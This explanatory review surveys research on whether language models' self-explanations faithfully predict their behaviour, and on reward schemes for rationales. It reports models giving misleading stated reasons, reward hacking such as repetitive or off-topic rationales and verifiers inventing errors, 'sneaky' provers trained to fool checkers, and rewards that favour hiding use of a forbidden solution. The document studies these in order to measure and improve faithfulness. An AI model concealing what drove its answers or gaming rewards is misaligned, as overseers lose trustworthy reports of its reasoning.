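### Neighboring cases from real data

Mayne and colleagues designed their test to avoid both problems:

1. The reference model, which is the model under study, answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it reads a patient's details and predicts whether the patient has heart disease.
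2. The researchers choose a second patient from the same dataset who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. A predictor model sees both patients and the reference model's answer for the first. It predicts the answer for the second, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The reference model gives its answer for the second patient, and the researchers check both predictions.

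The second question describes the patient in full, so the predictor mostly needs information about how the reference model weighs the features. Using real cases also avoids medically impossible patients.

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

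For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors were right 74.00% of the time without explanations and 81.38% with them:

(0.8138 − 0.7400) ÷ (1 − 0.7400) = 0.0738 ÷ 0.2600 = 0.284

The explanations therefore took the predictors 28.4% of the way from their original accuracy to perfect prediction. Qwen 3 4B's explanations produced almost the same gain, 7.44 points, but its NSG is lower, at 24.2%, because the predictors started from 69.25% accuracy and had more room to improve. An NSG of zero means the explanations made no difference on average, and a negative NSG means they made predictions worse.

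The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered three medical conditions, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five other models or members of the same families acted as predictors, and the main results average their accuracy.

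Every reference model's explanations helped predict what it would do next. NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 4B is a small model, but it scored higher than all the leading closed models. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but the closed models showed no clear trend with size.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%.

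The gain also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's prediction accuracy by 11.9 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 4.8. Part of the difference is that weaker predictors too often predicted that the answer would change. When the reference model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from correcting this bias, which is smaller in stronger predictors.

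A predictor's success can also serve as a training signal, as in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

### When every predictor is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

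In one scenario, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 should still have continued under that principle, but it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

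GPT-5.2 spared the women in both cases, so a preference for saving women would explain its choices better than the principle it gave. Two answers can't establish that preference, but they do show that the principle didn't determine both choices.

Models may not usually hide this kind of bias. In the income task, changes in race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more likely, but changes in education or occupation did. The researchers suggest that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to a task.

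The name "highly misleading" is also a little too strong. The definition covers any case where every predictor was wrong with the explanation, even if they would all have been wrong without it too. Some of these cases may have been impossible to predict, because the reference model's answers vary from run to run.

### Do models know something about themselves?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows NSG for the top three models in each family.

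| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

A model's own explanation was consistently but only slightly better than another model's, which achieved 88% to 95% of the same NSG. Most of the benefit therefore does not come from self-knowledge.

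The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Some of this information may come from the model's private chain of thought, which it can draw on when it writes the explanation. But the chain of thought can't be the whole reason, because the Gemma models don't write one, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept their advantage with reasoning turned off.

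A simpler possibility is that the replacement explanations described a different model's reasons. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited low salary, a junior position, age and education. The employee in the second case had been there longer and had more education, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors predicted a model's answer correctly when they used its own explanation and incorrectly when they used the other model's.

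GPT-5.2 could have written the better explanation without inspecting its own workings. If its training taught it to associate short service with quitting, that association could shape both its answer and its explanation. Claude was explaining its own answer and had no chance to study GPT-5.2's behavior. The comparison shows that explanations contain something specific to the model, but an outsider might still be able to learn it.

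A stricter test gives the outsider the same evidence. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples of how prompt edits had affected one of the two models, then had both predict how new edits would affect that model. They ran the experiment once for each model, and neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did.

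This doesn't directly contradict the result from Mayne and colleagues, because the predictions here were yes/no answers from two specially trained small models rather than written explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also note that an earlier study of the same two models found an advantage when it used planted cues. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that models may need more training data before it appears on varied tasks. Until someone gives outside models comparable evidence and asks them to write explanations, shared habits seem to explain the small advantage at least as well as privileged access does.

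### People gain confidence more than accuracy

The predictors in these experiments were language models. Hong and Roth also tested 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). Each person saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up without and with its explanation.

People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. By the formula above, the NSG for people would be only about 5%.

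In the same study, two AI judges predicted the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger judge's by about 15. These gains may exaggerate how much the judges learned, because the judges could decline to guess, and an explanation could raise the score just by making a judge willing to answer. Before it saw explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one set of yes/no questions, which is worse than random guessing. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so AI predictors are a poor substitute for people here.

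The participants' notes help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. For some questions, people could already predict the answer, and for others the explanation didn't cover the detail that had changed. Explanations could also distract people. One person changed a correct prediction to a wrong one, reasoning that because an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

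The much larger gains in the patient and employee data are probably due to the task as well as the predictor. A patient's record contains every feature a stated rule could apply to, whereas a new StrategyQA question may depend on facts missing from the explanation. The reference models were also newer than GPT-4. Nobody has yet shown that people would gain as much as AI predictors from the explanations Mayne and colleagues collected.

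### Written reasons or highlighted evidence

In June 2026, the same researchers compared self-written rationales with highlighted evidence turned into sentences. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The questions in each pair were about the same passage, and some could not be answered from it.

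The researchers found the highlighted evidence with MExGen, a method that alters parts of the passage and measures how the model's answer changes. They placed the most influential part after a fixed introduction, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to the second question. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly.

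| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Evidence reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Making the evidence more fluent didn't make it more useful, and single words were almost useless. A sentence copied from the passage was more useful than the model's own explanation of its answer, so a rationale in the model's own words is not necessarily better than a well-chosen highlight.

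The large gain from the chain of thought seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that Qwen 3's short final explanations helped predictors more than its chains of thought. Those chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant reasons in the longer text. The reading task differs because a chain of thought that repeats facts from the passage can help with another question about that passage, even if it reveals little about how the model makes decisions.

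Two details support this reading. Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but also of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. In one of the paper's examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office. This nearly gives away the model's response, which was that the passage didn't contain the answer. Using a second question makes leakage less likely, but it can still happen when the questions overlap.

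### Does a model need access to its own workings?

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that self-explanations are "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They give three reasons to doubt faithfulness. First, a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. Second, asking for an explanation may change the answer. Third, models can write coherent but misleading reasons because of flattery, invented facts or bias.

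The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a model can write an explanation that predicts its behavior without observing its own workings, as the example of the employee shows. If the same learned associations produce both the answer and the explanation, that may be what makes the explanation informative. The prediction results do not rebut the second reason, because the reference models explained themselves whenever they answered and might behave differently when nobody asks for an explanation. GPT-5.2's stated principle in the car dilemma is an example of the third point, a coherent but misleading reason.

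The paper also argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, because the tests depend on three assumptions that Herrewijnen and colleagues take from Jacovi and Goldberg. The results from Mayne and colleagues are relevant to all three.

| Assumption | Objection | Evidence from the prediction test |
|---|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way | Even one model can give different answers and explanations on different runs | Randomness limits Qwen3-32B's NSG to 77.8%, but its actual NSG was 35.6% |
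| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar | Removing a comma can change an answer | Three versions of the prompt gave Qwen3-32B an NSG between 26.3% and 29.9% |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | A model may ignore the input, or still detect a sentiment after researchers remove every emotional word | The test changes up to two features together and doesn't give each a separate score |

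The objections are serious for tests that delete words or depend on a single changed answer. They are less serious for an average over thousands of realistic cases, although that average can't establish the quality of any particular explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside in a footnote, describing it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

They propose judging self-explanations by whether these help people make decisions and act. For instance, a doctor could treat a model's reasons as arguments for and against a diagnosis and make the final decision. This is a sensible use, but faithfulness still needs testing because, as they also maintain, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model also needs to know how it will behave, which a prediction test measures.

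### Good predictions from the wrong cause

Prediction alone still isn't enough to establish faithfulness. Imagine a model that diagnoses heart disease from age alone but explains a positive diagnosis by pointing to high cholesterol. In the data, younger patients usually have lower cholesterol. A predictor that believes the explanation considers ten similar patients:

| Difference from the first patient | Patients | Does the model change its answer? | Does the predictor expect a change? |
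|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, with lower cholesterol | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Same age and cholesterol | 3 | No | No |
| Younger, with the same cholesterol | 1 | Yes | No |
| Same age, with lower cholesterol | 1 | No | Yes |

The predictor is right eight times out of ten. If it would have been right five times without the explanation, the NSG is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 60%, well above the average for any of the 18 models. Yet the explanation is wrong about the cause, because a patient who lowered their cholesterol would still get the same diagnosis.

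Realistic data can produce this error because real features tend to occur together. Changing one feature at a time can separate them, as Karvonen and colleagues did with prompts from real conversations. Gemma 3 27B misread a short program because its function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". It claimed that the function would return values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

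Single changes have the opposite weakness, since they can miss causes that work only in combination. A stronger test would use both realistic neighboring cases and targeted edits that separate features which usually change together. Even this test would show only which features of the input affect the answer, not how the model processes them. A faithful account of that processing might be useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but no person could use it to work out what the model will do.

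## Can rewards produce better rationales?

Developers can use an automatic measure of rationale quality as a reward. The score usually rises during training, but the model may have found a way to raise it without improving the rationales. A fair test needs a measure that wasn't used in training, such as the judgments of people who read the rationales. It also matters whether training for better rationales makes the answers less accurate.

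### Rewarding sense and support

In 2023, Ramnath and colleagues trained T5-Large, a model with 0.7 billion parameters, to write a rationale and then an answer. Their method, MARIO, starts with ordinary training on GPT-3's rationales, then trains the model further using four rewards. In the table, x is the question, r the rationale, ŷ the predicted label and y* the gold label.

| Reward | Formula |
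|---|---|
| Plausibility | Vera's score for r, from 0 to 1 |
| Consistency | p(y* \| x, r) − p(y* \| x) |
| Diversity | Share of two-word sequences in r that are distinct × the same share for three-word sequences × the same share for four-word sequences |
| Correctness | 1 if ŷ = y*, otherwise 0 |

The consistency reward is a version of Rationale Quality that uses probabilities instead of accuracy, so it also rewards label leakage.

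MARIO builds on Quark, the method that Joshi and colleagues used with their GEN-U score. Quark works in a loop:

1. The model writes rationales and answers for the training questions.
2. A reward scores each one.
3. The program sorts the samples by score into a fixed number of bins and labels each bin with a control token, a marker added to the text.
4. The model trains on the labeled samples, learning what kind of text goes with each token, and then writes new samples.

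After training, developers supply the token for the highest bin to get the best rationales. Unlike STaR, Quark keeps low-scoring samples and teaches the model to tell them apart from good ones.

Quark handles one reward at a time. Ramnath and colleagues extended it to multiple rewards in two ways. Classic MARIO gives every sample a separate token for each reward from the start. Additive MARIO introduces the rewards one after another, so the model might train first on consistency alone, then on consistency and plausibility together.

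The table shows the results on StrategyQA. The "Correct answers only" column is a variant of STaR.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Correct answers only | Classic MARIO | Additive MARIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.6% | 61.6% | 60.3% | 65.1% |
| Plausibility | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Diversity | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Consistency | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The gains in rationale scores are small, and the scores use the same metrics as the rewards. The independent evidence is a study in which three crowdworkers compared MARIO's rationale for each question with one from the model that had only ordinary training. At least two of the three preferred MARIO's rationale for 83.2% of questions on StrategyQA, 75.3% on QuaRel, 71.5% on OpenBookQA, 67.4% on NumerSense and 66.6% on QASC. Accuracy also rose on all five datasets, by 1.5 to 9.1 percentage points with the better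 variant.

The crowdworkers saw the correct answer, so they may have marked down rationales that argued for a wrong one. But a 7-point difference in accuracy can't explain most of an 83% preference.

Automatic scores can be nearly the same even when people clearly prefer one model's rationales. On OpenBookQA, MARIO and the STaR variant had almost equal accuracy (66.1% and 65.9%), and their average rationale scores differed by no more than 0.01. But people preferred MARIO's rationales for 69.7% of questions and the STaR variant's for 22.9%.

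### Higher scores for worse text

Ramnath and colleagues also tried rewarding factual accuracy. They asked a larger model whether each rationale was factually correct and used its probability of "yes" as the reward. The small model learned to repeat itself. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice, which is true but doesn't help answer the question.

They then added the diversity reward. Its formula gives the repeated sentence a score of 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9, or about 0.22. The same sentence written once scores 1, the maximum, though it is no more relevant. With both rewards, the model began to write incomplete rationales. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to experience hypothermia, it only defined hypothermia. Neither reward depended on the question, so the model could score well without addressing it.

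### Justification or disclosure

Cheah and colleagues object that MARIO's consistency reward favors persuasive justifications and may discourage a model from disclosing its biases. Suppose a user's remark leads a model to answer that Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A rationale about balance and strength gives a simulator a good reason to predict "yes". Disclosing the remark's influence probably gives the simulator a weaker reason, so the reward would favor the rationale that hides the cause.

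Like Rationale Quality, the reward also tends to penalize accurate explanations of wrong answers, because it uses the gold label.

Ramnath and colleagues mainly wanted rationales that help readers. They chose the gold label because misleading rationales don't, and they describe their rationale properties as independent of the model's prediction. By that standard, the human preferences count as a success. However, they also describe the rationales as explaining the model's reasoning process, and none of the four rewards tests whether they do. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat MARIO's rationales as faithful. Rewarding disclosure requires evidence about what changed the model's answer, which MARIO doesn't collect.

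### Comparing a model's reasons with an expert's

A reward model can also write rationales. Generative reward models explain which of two responses is better before choosing one, and developers usually train them only to match human choices. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested whether the models' reasons matched those of human experts too:

1. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points, leaving out generic opinions and duplicates. The researchers kept examples with three to seven points.
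2. The model under test listed a fixed number of reasons, such as five, with the most important first, and then chose a response.
3. Another model scored each possible match between a human point and a model's reason from 0 to 1. Vague reasons scored 0.
4. A program found the set of matches with the highest total, using each point and each reason only once.

The Rationale Consistency score is that total divided by the number of human points, averaged over all examples. The one-to-one rule prevents a broad reason, such as "B follows the instructions better", from earning credit for several specific points.

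In one example, a user asked for short advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100. The expert preferred response B and made four points: A omitted the product's name, A used hashtags, A exceeded 100 characters, and B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 identified three of the four points and scored 75%. o3-mini listed B's emoji, clear labels and heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, but didn't check the length, and scored 0%.

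Across the whole test, the two models chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", although a model can rely on superficial reasons without intending to deceive.

The best of 19 models scored only around 0.4. This is slightly better than it sounds, because a list of five reasons can match at most five of an expert's seven points, or 71%. A second expert might also disagree with some of those points, such as the complaint about hashtags. A model gets no credit for a valid reason the expert didn't mention, so the score measures agreement with the expert more than the quality of the argument.

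The choice of model for matching the reasons made little difference. Scores from Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1 were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983).

### Multiplying the rewards

Wang and colleagues then used a related score to train generative reward models with GRPO:

Reward = rationale score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 for the correct choice and 0 otherwise. The rationale score, called average precision, is higher when matching reasons come early in the list. At each matching reason, the program calculates the share of reasons so far that match. It then adds these shares and divides the total by the number of points the expert made. If the expert made four points and the model matched two of them with its first and third reasons, the score is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4, or 0.42. If the matches came fourth and fifth, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4, or 0.16.

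A hypothetical group of four outputs illustrates an effect of multiplication that addition lacks. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Verdict | Rationale score | Sum | Advantage with sum | Product | Advantage with product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 | 1.6 | +0.8 | 0.6 | +0.45 |
| Right | 0 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.15 |
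| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.15 |

Adding the rewards for the verdict and the reasons trains the model to produce more outputs with a correct verdict and worthless reasons. Multiplying them makes such outputs less likely and reinforces only the output in which both the verdict and the reasons are right. But if no output in the group gets both right, every product is zero and the model learns nothing from that example, whereas addition would still teach it to prefer correct verdicts.

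Rewarding the rationale alone didn't work either. The model learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

| Rationale Consistency | Before training | Verdict reward only | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data as in training | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

These scores aren't fully independent of the reward, because the test used a similar method to match the reasons, though with a different model. The gain on creative writing was only 1.4 points, so a lot of what the model learned didn't carry over to a new subject.

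A separate check for flaws gives better evidence. DeepSeek-R1 flagged reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other. Such reasons made up 17.8% of the total before training, 62.0% after training on verdicts alone, and 0.05% after training with the combined reward.

Verdicts also became more accurate. The larger of two models scored 87.1% on RM-Bench when trained with the combined reward and 84.9% with the verdict-only reward. On JudgeBench, the scores were 82.0% and 75.7%. The researchers also used both versions to train another language model. The combined version raised that model's creative writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. Its score on hard prompts rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, an increase within the margin of error.

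### When expert reasons are scarce

Few datasets include detailed explanations from experts, so *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write reference rationales from the correct verdict or, where available, several people's comments. In training, another AI judge decided whether the reward model's rationale captured the main reasons in the reference. The reward was 1 if the verdict was correct and the rationale passed, and 0 otherwise. This also multiplies the two scores, but gives no partial credit to a rationale that includes only some of the reasons.

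Lai and colleagues call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "spurious correctness". In one invented conversation, a user is upset after a bad presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder response, but only because that response has bullet points. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences.

| Training | Right verdicts | Share of right verdicts with the wrong reasons | Right on both counts |
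|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Verdict reward only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

Accuracy rose slightly here and matched that of the verdict-only model on another dataset. The improvement in reasons is harder to interpret because Gemini 3 Pro, the final judge, had also written the references used by both it and the training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. When Gemini was tested, only 5.6% of its correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, the lowest share of any model. This is unsurprising because it was judging its own answers against its own references.

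The more independent test is to use these models to train others. Two existing reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had similar verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), but RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. When Lai and colleagues trained a model on each one's judgments, the reward rose in both cases. The model trained with Qwen3-14B improved on other tests, but the performance of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

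They then trained Qwen3-8B with several reward models and averaged its scores on eight tests. The average was 59.7 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with R-Align, compared with 57.6 for one trained on verdicts alone. The same reward model with no special training produced 58.1, so training on verdicts alone had made it slightly less useful. With R-Align, however, Qwen3-8B's score on a test of following instructions fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

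Across the reward models, the share of cases that were right on both counts predicted these averages much better than verdict accuracy did. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.947 for that share and 0.366 for verdict accuracy. The comparison included only about seven reward models, many of them closely related, so the exact values are uncertain.

### Making the reasoning match the answer

A simpler goal is for the rationale to lead to the answer the model gives. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *CORA* that outcome-only training often fails to achieve this in models that accept images and text. They had GPT-5 compare the conclusion of each chain of thought with the final answer in about 719,000 outputs from four small models during training. Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common. When the two differed, the final answer was correct more often than the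 conclusion, which suggests that the models had found other ways to reach the answer.

CORA adds a reward for agreement between the chain of thought and the final answer. A small classifier uses natural language inference to estimate the probability that "The final answer is..." follows from the question and chain of thought. The classifier agreed with GPT-5's labels 87% of the time overall but only 81% on mathematics.

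Instead of multiplying the rewards, CORA compares each reward with its own group average:

Advantage = α × (task reward − its average) ÷ its standard deviation + β × (agreement reward − its average) ÷ its standard deviation

The task reward covers the answer and its format, while α and β set the weight of each part. Keeping the task and agreement rewards separate matters late in training, when most answers in a group may be equally correct but their agreement scores still vary. If the program added the rewards before computing the advantage, agreement could dominate it.

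Cao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On a puzzle test, adding the rewards first reduced mismatches to 0.55%, compared with 3.37% for CORA, but accuracy was 75.3%, compared with CORA's 76.6%. Accuracy was lower than CORA's on all five tests.

Compared with outcome-only training, CORA reduced mismatches in 17 of 20 combinations of model and test and raised accuracy in 15. Results were best for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which improved on both measures in every test. For the smallest model, accuracy on the MathVision test fell from 15.4% to 11.7%, and mismatches rose from 47.0% to 54.8%.

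GPT-5 measured the final mismatches, but the classifier that supplied the reward had been trained on GPT-5's labels, so the check is only partly independent. It also measures only whether a rationale agrees with the answer, so bad reasoning can pass. On MathVision, the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's outputs that were consistent and correct rose from 9.1% to 15.5%, while the share that were consistent and wrong rose from 30.2% to 53.8%. The rationale with the fictitious Olympic medal would also pass, because it clearly supports the answer "yes".

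### Rewards for rigorous proofs

In mathematics, a reward can require every step to be justified. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and an expert's.

This left the same gap that Wang and colleagues found in reward models. The verifier could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting errors that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scoring accuracy stayed the same.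 The 0.96 isn't independent evidence, because it came from the meta-verifier used in training.

The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. If its output has the right format, its reward is:

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of self-analysis

If the quality of the self-analysis is 1 whenever the model scores its proof accurately, three cases are:

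| Proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

Adding the rewards together is useful because a model that can't solve a problem still gets some reward for recognizing that its proof is flawed, but none for calling it correct. Before this training, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

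In an independent check, human experts judged that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the highest human score was 90. These results also depended on a very large search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and revised them for up to 16 rounds, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward.

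In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to a model with 4 billion parameters. They first trained the model on 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, including some wrong ones. To set the reward, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a 7-point marking scheme for each problem. One scheme gave 1 point for establishing an inequality, 4 for proving that a sequence is bounded and 2 for proving that it repeats. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, then graded each attempt. Partial credit lets the model learn from an incomplete proof, which would earn nothing under an all-or-nothing reward.

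Scores on two proof benchmarks rose along with the reward. The finished model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench and 45% on ProofBench, or 57% and 63% when it could use up to 2 million tokens (word fragments) per problem. Qu and colleagues had removed benchmark problems from the training data. The model also scored 68% on a test that checks only final answers, far more than other models of its size, so rewarding full proofs didn't make it worse at finding answers.

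### Rewards for solutions that people can check

A rigorous proof may still be hard to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied legibility, or how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is right. They first trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. As training continued, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

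To prevent this, the researchers trained two models in a game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions meant to convince a much smaller model, the verifier, that they are correct. The solutions should be correct when the prover plays the helpful role and incorrect when it plays the sneaky role. Training alternates between the two models, so the verifier learns to detect the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds and the prover then has to find more convincing ones.

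Let V be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for its group. The most successful reward was:

- V if V is positive and the solution fits the role
- −V if V is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1 if V is zero or negative

Another reward put correctness first and gave a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't fit the role. It worked less well, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that solutions from the two roles came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

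The human checks were independent of the reward. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's, and more of them were correct. People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method therefore also produces a model good at writing convincing wrong solutions.

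Accuracy was higher than the starting model's but lower than with outcome-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at about 20 points, with 60% accuracy instead of 80%. The game's success also depends on the verifier's size. A verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute, worked well, while one a tenth of that size made training unstable. One as large as the prover led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions.

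Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with the 2023 model Llama 2 7B. They trained a solver only to answer correctly, then used the game to train a translator that turns the solver's work into a form the verifier can check.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
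| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy stayed about the same. Kim and Lee report that its solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test the solutions on people. There is no independent evidence yet that the translations are easier to check.

The translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers. In the theoretical version of the game, whenever the solver is wrong, the translator must convince the verifier of an incorrect answer, just as its sneaky counterpart does. Even when the answer is right, the reward only requires the translator to preserve it, so the clear solution a reader sees may not follow the steps the solver took.

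## Does training make rationales more or less faithful?

Training can make rationales more faithful or less so. If the reward depends only on how a response reads, a model can learn to leave out influences that a reader would object to. To reward a model for disclosing these influences, developers have to know what affected the answer. They usually find out by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes.

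### Why hiding an influence can pay

A reward model normally receives the prompt and the response, but no record of how the language model reached its answer. Suppose a prompt contains the solution to a math problem and an instruction not to use it, and the language model copies the solution and adds plausible working. The reward model can detect the violation if the response mentions the copying, but otherwise the language model appears to have solved the problem itself.

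Training can raise the reward by making the model stop using the solution or stop mentioning it. Only the first makes the model get fewer answers right.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, checked whether an existing reward model creates an incentive to hide the use of a supplied solution. For each of 200 problems, a language model wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer in which it admitted using the solution, and a correct answer in which it didn't mention the solution. When the prompt prohibited using the solution, the reward model scored correct answers with an admission lower than correct answers without one. When the prompt had no such rule, it gave both kinds of correct answer high scores.

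### What selection and training did

Ferreira and colleagues then tested the effect on Llama 3.1 8B in two settings. In "Math Book", the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes the solution and an instruction not to use it. In "BiasQA", the model picks "he" or "she", or a similar pair of pronouns, for a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker. The prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

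The researchers measured how much the model used the forbidden information by replacing the solution with one for an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

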